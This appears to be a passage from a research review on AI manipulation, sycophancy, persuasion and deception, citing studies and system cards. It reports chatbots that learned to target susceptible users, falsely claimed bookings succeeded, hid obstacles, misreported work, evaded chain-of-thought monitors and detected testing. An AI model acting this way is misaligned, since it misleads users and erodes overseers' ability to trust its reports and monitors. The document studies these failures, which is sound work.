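The definitions disagree most clearly when applied to the same examples:

- **Smoking warning:** A health service's chatbot, trained to get smokers to quit, shows one of them an accurate picture of a diseased lung. The smoker already knows the risks.
- **Flattering tutor:** A tutoring chatbot trained on students' ratings praises a mediocre essay as excellent.
- **One-sided feed:** A feed trained to keep people watching shows a user only stories that support one political party. All are true, and the user doesn't know how the feed chooses them.
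- **Secret sponsor:** A bank pays a chatbot's operator, who adds a hidden instruction to recommend its savings account. The chatbot describes the account accurately but does not mention the payment.
- **Pleading companion:** A companion app, trained to keep conversations going, begs a user not to log off because it will be lonely.

Only a few of the verdicts below come from the definitions' authors, and the rest are inferences from the definitions. The row for trickery does not address intent.

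| Definition | Smoking warning | Flattering tutor | One-sided feed | Secret sponsor | Pleading companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, as hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if sales raise its reward | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues, requiring all four features | No | Only with intent and harm | Only with intent and harm | Only with incentive, intent and harm | Probably not |
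| El-Sayed and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |

On Kenton and colleagues' account, the smoking warning is manipulative because it may bypass deliberation and the chatbot's objective rewards the result. El-Sayed and colleagues list provoking negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, but they also accept that emotion can be part of good reasoning, so their verdict depends on whether the picture helps the smoker appreciate a real danger or just frightens them.

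The feed comes closest to what Walter meant by algorithmic manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking as a way to influence a choice, but they consider recommendation systems only when combined with generative AI. If the definition required intent and harm, someone would have to show that the feed planned its effect and that the user was worse off.

Kenton and colleagues' definition doesn't fit the sponsored chatbot well. The operator benefits if the user opens an account, but the model may not, because it need not be rewarded for the sale. The definition works better for manipulation that a system has learned than for manipulation that its owner has ordered, which makes sense given that they set malicious use aside. Disclosing the payment would largely solve the problem, because the user could then discount the advice. A similar notice on the companion app would help less,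 because people can know that a plea is meant to keep them online and still feel guilty about leaving.

### Systems without intentions

Noggle describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a platform's screens and keeps whichever gets more people to buy something. It could end up using tricks that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely like manipulation. Another option is to attribute the intention to the designer. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) accepts that this can work, but notes that this is more complicated when a system acts autonomously from its designer, as with deep learning.

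Klenk shows how manipulation can occur without an intention to manipulate. Website owners can buy tools that test different designs on visitors and automatically install the most successful one. An owner who only wants more sales may never look closely at the winning design, and so can't have intended any tricks it contains. Klenk therefore defines manipulation by indifference, as influence that aims at an effect through a method that was not chosen to show people reasons. The aim can simply be a function, such as the purpose of a "watch next" button, so the definition can apply to a system without intentions.

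By this standard, the tutor, the feed, the sponsored chatbot and the companion app are all manipulative. The smoking warning is manipulative if the health service would have used any picture that worked, but not if it wanted to make a real danger vivid. The standard may wrongly count the job applicant's suit as manipulative, since applicants often wear one because it works. Klenk agrees that the suit is not manipulative, and he could answer that it also gives the employer a reason to hire them by showing that they take the job seriously.

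Whether a system has intentions matters more for assigning blame than for fixing the system. A developer trying to stop a companion app from pleading with users does not need to know whether the app intends to manipulate them. A strict intent requirement would also suit alignment work poorly, because it could exclude manipulation that a system learned without anyone wanting it to.

### Open manipulation

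Carroll and colleagues argue that influence must be covert to count as manipulation. They reason that people who know they are being influenced are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Klenk's examples suggest that this leaves something out. An estate agent might fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers who recognize the trick might still like the house better. Some companies make subscriptions so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they know what is happening. These customers haven't agreed to the influence, but they can still cancel, so they haven't been coerced in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

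Requiring only that the motive be hidden might cover a companion app whose user doesn't know that its developer rewards longer conversations, but not the nagging teenager, whose motive is obvious. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but fails for guilt trips and other emotional tactics. Klenk objects on moral grounds that if manipulation has to be hidden, the natural remedy is to teach people to spot it, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

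Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines a statement as manipulative if it moves people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with the relevant information and enough time to think. Neither secrecy nor intent is necessary. On this definition, the smoking warning would usually be acceptable, because most smokers would presumably endorse quitting. The companion app would be manipulative if the user, on reflection, would rather have gone to bed. The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to work out what the user would have chosen, and a company that profits from long conversations has a conflict of interest in making that judgment.

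### Manipulation for a person's own good

Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. Noggle thinks this may well be justified, but that it would still have been better to find an honest way to help her. Many people share the view that there is always something wrong with manipulation, though a good enough purpose can outweigh it. Akbulut and colleagues use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because, in their view, manipulation always involves process harm.

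Not everyone thinks manipulation is wrong in itself. Cohen argues that it isn't typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to calm one another's insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. Consent also matters. Carroll and colleagues mention a user who asks a recommendation system to get them to learn more mathematics. It would be odd to say that the system wronged this user by succeeding, at least if the user had agreed to its methods.

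In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) present PUPPET, a taxonomy of manipulative dialogue that separates whether a conversation is manipulative from whether the manipulation is wrong. Identifying manipulation depends on how far the influence is hidden, whether it exploits weaknesses, and whether it is tailored to the individual. The weaknesses can involve emotions, social norms or attention. A conversation doesn't need all of these features to count as manipulative. Once it does count, whether the manipulation is wrong depends on whether it serves the user or a competing interest, how vulnerable the user is, whether they can undo what they were steered into, and how much power the other side has over them.

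For their experiments, Shen and colleagues wrote harmful and prosocial versions of five hidden incentives: making users dependent, putting productivity before well-being, collecting data, selling things, and influencing what people believe about an issue. In their example, a user complains of having nobody to talk to. A chatbot secretly aiming to increase dependence might present itself as the only one the user can turn to, and mention that it knows the user is introverted. In the prosocial version, it gives genuine support that leaves the user free to decide. That version hardly seems manipulative, so it is a weak test of whether good ends can justify manipulation.

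A better test would be a chatbot that secretly used a smoker's health anxieties to get them to quit. PUPPET would classify this as manipulation because it is hidden, is tailored to the smoker and exploits a weakness. The smoker would benefit and could start smoking again, but anxiety makes a person more vulnerable. The taxonomy lists these considerations without ranking them, so two people could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the chatbot did anything wrong.

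## How chatbots come to manipulate, and how much they sway people

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people even if its developers don't want it to. Preference training rewards approval, and a manipulative answer sometimes wins approval that an honest one would not. To study how much chatbots can change what people believe or do, researchers have had many thousands of people talk to chatbots instructed to persuade them.

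### How rewarding approval can reward manipulation

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot's answers vary somewhat by chance, and training makes answers like those with a thumbs-up more likely and answers like those with a thumbs-down less likely. The developer releases the adjusted model, collects new ratings and repeats the process. Nothing in the process checks why a user approved, so if a certain sort of user gives a comforting lie a thumbs-up, the model becomes more likely to tell such users comforting lies.

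Take some invented numbers. Of all users, 95% approve of an honest answer with probability 0.8 and of a manipulative one with probability 0.7. The other 5% are susceptible, and approve of an honest answer with probability 0.3 and of a manipulative one with probability 0.9. The average approval then depends on how the chatbot behaves:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 | 0.775 |
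| Always manipulative | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Manipulative only with susceptible users | 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.805 |

The chatbot scores highest when it manipulates only the susceptible users and lowest when it manipulates everyone. The developer would see approval rise from 77.5% to 80.5%, which looks like an ordinary improvement. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find about five manipulative ones, and a tester who posed as a confident, independent user would find none.

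The chatbot needs some way to tell users apart, but it can be unsure who is susceptible. Manipulating a susceptible user raises the chance of approval by 0.6, while manipulating anyone else lowers it by 0.1. If p is the probability that a particular user is susceptible, manipulation raises the expected chance of approval when 0.6p is greater than 0.1(1 − p), or when p is above one in seven (about 14%). Without any hints, p is 5% for every user, so the chatbot gets more approval by being honest. A few signs of loneliness or deference might raise p above 14%, and the chatbot would then gain by manipulating people who are probably not susceptible.

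Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user feedback can lead a chatbot to manipulate users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. In one setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that returned an error, and the simulated users tended to give it lower ratings for mentioning errors. After training, it claimed that bookings had gone through, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. In another, simulated users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft, as they might to a therapist, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly.

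The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users but still gave everyone else suitable advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

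The problem was difficult to fix. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

The experiment is now two years old, and the researchers set up its simulated users to reward bad answers. It shows that a model can learn through training to find a susceptible minority if there is one, but not how large that minority is among real people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, offers some evidence on this. A relatively small share of the conversations had the potential to disempower users in ways they would regret, but users gave these a thumbs-up more often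 than the baseline rate. The mechanism depends on this kind of approval, although another possibility raised in the study is that people have a robust wish to defer to somebody else.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user rather than give accurate answers or good advice. It can come from the same process when many of the people whose ratings the developer uses like agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this mathematically for the common version of preference training, in which a second model supplies the reward.

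In their idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward for that answer and β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model originally agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and that raters' slight preference for agreement gives the agreeing answer a reward one point higher. With β at 1, agreement rises to about 40%. With β at 2, it rises to about 65%, so the model usually agrees with the false belief.

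The formula also shows that training has little sycophancy to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Giving corrections higher rewards on average isn't enough to prevent amplification, because when β is large, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh many corrections with moderate rewards. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level. A developer who used this penalty would still have to know when the user was wrong, to avoid training the chatbot to contradict users who are right.

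On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

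The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went with the users' ratings. By that Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

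This is the clearest real case of user approval misleading a developer, because OpenAI relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to decide to release it. How much the thumbs-up data contributed is less clear, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also did not report that the model singled out susceptible people, as the model in the 2024 experiment did.

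Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) is the most thorough study of how sycophancy affects users. They found that across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

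An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. In the other, people read about an imaginary quarrel and a single reply, and the effects were larger, at about two points and one and a half points. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more, and were more inclined to use it again.

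The ratings matter as much as the change in judgment, because a developer would train on them. But the study compared two chatbots, and the one that wasn't sycophantic may have talked some people into apologizing, in which case the gap overstates the effect of flattery alone. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites other experiments with similar results, in which people came away from agreeable chatbots with more extreme and more certain attitudes, and rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic.

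### Chatbots with instructions to steer people

A chatbot's operator can also tell it to steer people. Akbulut and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy, how they would divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. Most then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges and gave their opinion again.

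In the *explicit steering* condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the *non-explicit* condition, they gave it a similar hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Instead of chatting, a control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material.

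Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up or risk part of a small bonus, for example to support a campaign or try a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional, as the researchers explained at the end.

The table gives odds ratios relative to the control group, with explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second. A value of 1 means no difference, and bold marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the model's goal.

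| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Switched sides | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

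Odds ratios look bigger than the percentage differences behind them. In finance, 65% of those who started on the other side switched after explicit steering, 62% after non-explicit steering and 35% after reading the cards. A gap of 27 to 30 percentage points is still a large effect for a short chat about where to invest.

In health, the chatbot did little better than the cards, and when it wasn't instructed to manipulate, it was worse than they were at strengthening people's views. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable. The cards may also have been more persuasive in health because they were written as reviews from a focus group. Results also varied by country, with Indian participants differing significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tested its model only on British voters would learn little about how it affects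 Indian investors.

In the policy conversations, the researchers used another model to look for their eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of answers under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the chatbot sometimes used manipulation that nobody had requested. The higher rate under explicit steering brought no significant gain on any of the policy outcomes. People tended to change their minds less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

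These are only correlations. A model might use guilt because the person is already resisting, and guilt would then look ineffective even if it worked a little. The automatic judge was right about 95% of the time on clear cases, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set the researchers had chosen to be hard.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran much larger experiments to find what increases a chatbot's influence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed British political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average agreement, on a 100-point scale, between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.

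People often worry about bigger models and about messages tailored to the individual, as Cambridge Analytica offered. A tenfold increase in computing power made models about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points.

How developers trained a model after its initial training made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is close to preference training, but it rewards persuasion instead of approval. It raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial one, so a propagandist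 would not need access to the best systems.

Some instructions also made models more persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Appealing to the person's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to be persuasive. In general, the more checkable claims a model made in a conversation, the more it persuaded people.

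The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to focus on facts and evidence, and 78% under other instructions. In the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The evidence suggests that inaccurate claims did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the increase was so small, but across all the conditions, inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts seems to run out of true ones and make inaccurate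 claims instead.

The same approach has since proved more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters they had since coached. Speed and volume therefore seem to explain most of the advantage, with little sign that the AI is especially skilled at rhetoric.

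### Why persuasion is not yet manipulation

An experiment that only compares opinions before and after a conversation cannot show whether a good argument or a guilt trip changed people's minds. Some of what these experiments measured was surely rational persuasion through facts. But in the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted around 14 minutes, which is too fast for anyone to check them. People were also bad at noticing false claims, and a persuader's share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

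Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations that their data cannot separate. A longer list of arguments may be more likely to include one that matters to the person, which would be legitimate persuasion. Or people may rely on a mental shortcut and take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Researchers could learn more by correcting the false claims afterwards and seeing whose views changed back, or by giving other people the same material and plenty of time to check it. The second test would come close to the "semi-ideal" conditions in Tarsney's definition.

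### Whether the effects carry over to ordinary life

Laboratory experiments probably overstate how much a chatbot could sway the public, because participants are paid to take part, whereas most people have other things to do with their time. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results. Pay doesn't fully explain why their participants kept talking, since they could have stopped after two exchanges for the same fee but averaged seven. However, they were already taking a survey, and a campaign would first have to persuade people to start a conversation with its chatbot.

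The experiments also exposed participants to only one side. A voter in a real campaign hears from the other party, the news and their friends, and if both parties use equally good chatbots, some of the effects may cancel out. Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't look up the invented charities, whereas a real investor could search for the fund's name.

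Mistakes also have more serious consequences outside the laboratory, where a decision may involve a pension and not just a small bonus. The evidence on whether chatbots affect donations is mixed. In the policy studies, the chatbot changed people's opinions but had no clear effect on whether they donated part of their bonus of about three dollars. In another of the 2026 experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7.

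These objections apply less to sycophancy. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister is already paying attention, the sister isn't there to give her side, and the user may return tomorrow with another question. Averages can also hide serious harm. If a chatbot drastically changed the behaviour of 2% of its users and didn't affect anyone else, most of these experiments would show a tiny average effect.

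The persuasion fades, but not completely. A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The 2026 researchers contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The lasting effect on attitudes is evidence that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, a question that matters most for people who talk to a chatbot every day.

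## False statements: error, indifference and deception

The chatbots in the 2025 persuasion experiments made many inaccurate claims, although the researchers mostly hadn't asked for any. Such claims can have several causes, which call for different remedies.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by itself, to check the 200 links on a website. The agent reports that they all work, but 12 are dead. If the checking tool wrongly listed those 12 as live, the agent made an honest error. If it never ran the tool and wrote the sentence that usually ends such reports, it was indifferent to whether that sentence was true. If its training favoured reports of success over admissions of failure, the report may be *functional deception*, which has the effect of deception whatever is going on inside the system. The agent lied if it had found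 the 12 dead links but wanted the user to believe there were none.

These causes can overlap, since training that favours good news may make an agent indifferent to the truth. Lying is the hardest to establish because it requires the agent to have something like a belief and an intention.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to lead others away from it, a bullshitter can ignore it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots, arguing that a language model is built to produce text that resembles human writing rather than to convey the truth. People usually call a model's false statements hallucinations, which suggests that it has misperceived the world.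 On their account, the model isn't built to perceive the world, and it works the same way when its statements happen to be true.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, whose speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. The paper confidently classifies ChatGPT's output as soft bullshit. Whether ChatGPT also produces the hard kind depends on whether it has intentions.

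The argument is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict text. Even that model has to get many facts right, because the text it predicts is often correct about them. Most of what people write about Paris, for example, places it in France. Developers now also reward models for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Hicks and his colleagues could reply that such a model has only learned to pass the check, and may be as indifferent to truth as before when its answers aren't checked.

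One way to test for indifference is to remove the model's means of finding the answer and see whether it answers anyway. OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a web search, disables the search tool, and counts how often the final answer doesn't mention that search was unavailable. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both were set to reason as long as possible.

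### Functional deception

Kenton and colleagues take their definition from research on animal signals, with one change. A system deceives a person if:

1. The person registers something, Y, from the system. Y may include the withholding of a signal.
2. The person responds in a way that (a) benefits the system and (b) is appropriate if Y means X.
3. X is not the case.

In the website example, Y is the agent's report and X is the claim that every link works. The user publishes the site, which would be sensible if X were true. Whether this benefits the agent depends on its objective, as in their definition of manipulation. The report is deceptive if the objective rewards the user's acceptance of it, and an error if the user's response makes no difference to the reward.

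Taken literally, the benefit condition counts some simple errors as deception. Suppose a chatbot trained on users' ratings misreads a timetable and gives a user the wrong departure time. The user, who doesn't know this yet, gives the answer a thumbs-up. All the conditions hold, but the chatbot only made a mistake, and the right time would have pleased the user just as much. It helps to ask whether the truth would have benefited the system less. It would have in the travel-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, so the chatbot's false reports of successful bookings look like deception.

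Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, like their definition of manipulation, doesn't require intent. It also counts white lies, though they think the system could usually give the help a white lie provides honestly instead.

AI systems can learn to deceive without being designed to. In a 2017 experiment, a negotiating agent learned to do so by practising against itself. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. This relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Rewarding a system for being convincing could itself encourage deception, because a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth. This worry is more serious now that chatbots can produce claims so quickly that a judge has little time to check them.

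### Leaving out an obstacle

Kenton and colleagues changed the biologists' definition of deception to include withheld signals. Biologists had left them out because animals that are fighting or choosing a mate aren't expected to cooperate. But people want an AI system to cooperate, and someone who hands it a task expects to be told if something goes wrong.

A finding from November 2026 is a good test of this clause. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as the old one, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

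For example, a manager might ask an agent to add up sales from four spreadsheets, one of which is missing. The agent adds up the other three and sends the total without comment. The manager assumes the total covers all four and forwards it to the board, which would be appropriate if the assumption were true. The definition fits this case, but it would fit nearly as well without the clause about withholding, because the manager misunderstands a signal the agent sent, namely the total. The clause matters more when the agent sends nothing. If it notices the missing file on Monday and says nothing until the deadline on Friday, the manager has only its silence to interpret.

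The clause doesn't make every omission deceptive. For example, an agent that doesn't mention that a spreadsheet was slow to open hasn't led anyone to believe something false.

It is harder to say whether the benefit condition holds, because a count of omissions does not show whether training rewarded them. Training might have done so if the people or models grading the work saw only the final reports and preferred those without bad news. OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can therefore report obstacles when told to, so inability is a poor explanation, but indifference and functional deception both remain possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the stronger word in the name of one test, "Blocker Deception".

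The manager gets the same total whatever the cause, but the cause affects how OpenAI should fix the problem. Instructions may be enough for a careless model, whereas a model that has learned to hide bad news has to be trained with different rewards.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. Someone who learned from an outdated textbook can be honest but wrong. A flatterer who praises a good essay while thinking it is bad is dishonest, even though the praise is accurate.

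To test a model's honesty, researchers need some idea of what it believes. In MASK, a 2025 benchmark, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI first asked models neutral questions and treated their consistent answers as beliefs. They then asked again in a situation that pressured the models to answer differently, as a company might pressure its press officer. The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts, and honesty by comparing the two answers. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Those models are now old, but the result shows why a high accuracy score can't replace a test of honesty.

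OpenAI also measures the two separately. To test factual accuracy, it takes ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a mistake, removes identifying details, and has the new model answer instead. It then counts how many answers contain any factual error and how many repeat the reported mistake. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second.

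To test honesty, OpenAI uses coding tasks selected because models are prone to misreport their work on them. A model fails if its final message misleads the user, for example by falsely claiming that it completed an action, checked a result or is still working in the background. With both models reasoning as long as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If an agent reports a check that does not appear in the record of its actions, researchers can call the report false without any theory of what models believe.

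OpenAI picked difficult cases for both tests, so the results don't show how often these failures occur in ordinary use. For the honesty tests, it also removed the instructions its products normally give the model to prevent such behaviour. The improvement wasn't steady, since GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released two months later, left out more obstacles.

None of these tests establishes lying in the full sense. The best evidence of intention is probably the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. If the model wrote there that the manager wouldn't notice the fourth spreadsheet was missing, that would be strong evidence that it meant to deceive. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its notes, and better at controlling what they contain. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at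 evading monitors that read its notes. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. Even so, a lack of incriminating notes is becoming weaker evidence of honesty.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests would score as honest. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The functional definition helps here because researchers can apply it without determining a model's intentions.

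### True but misleading statements

A true statement can still deceive. Suppose a buyer asks a car dealer's chatbot whether a car has ever been in an accident, and the chatbot replies that the car passed its inspection last month. If the buyer takes that to mean no, and the car has been in an accident, Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception can apply. Their third condition concerns what the person takes the statement to mean, and does not require the statement to be false.

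The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer can quote a real rule correctly and still mislead a reader in Scotland. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar weakness, in which chatbots get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

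Checking an answer sentence by sentence will miss this. The grader has to consider who is asking and what they are likely to conclude, which may differ between readers. Every short answer also leaves something out, so a model that tried to rule out every false impression would overwhelm its users with caveats. A reasonable standard might be whether the omitted fact would change what the user does next. It would for the car buyer, and for a Scottish voter who needs to know what to bring to the polling station.

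### Whether a model can produce disinformation

If a chatbot invents a court case and a student believes it, the chatbot has produced misinformation. If the student learns that the case is invented and cites it anyway to win an argument, it becomes disinformation, because the student is using it to deceive. The label can therefore change as a text passes from one person to another.

A model that has learned to deceive although nobody wanted it to is harder to classify. Its output is deceptive by the standard of Kenton and colleagues, but they class disinformation under malicious use by people, so on their usage a model can deceive someone without producing disinformation. One could instead count the model itself as the party that intends to deceive. If researchers had good evidence that a model had planned to spread a false belief, it would seem pedantic not to call its output disinformation.

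For present systems, reserving "disinformation" for human purposes has a practical benefit, because it helps investigators know whom to look for. A campaign has organisers whom a platform can ban or a court can punish. If a model hides bad news because of its training, the developer has to change the training, and searching for a propagandist would waste time. A company might fall in between if it knows its model regularly invents sources and releases it anyway. It may not want to deceive anyone, but it resembles Frankfurt's bullshitter.

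Walter's question about disinformation allows only for honest and deceitful sources, but a chatbot can fairly be described as neither when it makes many of its mistakes.

### Errors in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest study of how AI assistants handle the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

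beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* reports that 45% of the AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a problem in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, largely because of poor sourcing. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant in the study.

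The 45% rate of misrepresentation in that title includes answers with significant sourcing problems, even if everything they say about the event is true, so it is not the share of false answers. The 20% figure is closer to what most people would mean by getting the news wrong, and it is still high for a service people use to find out what happened.

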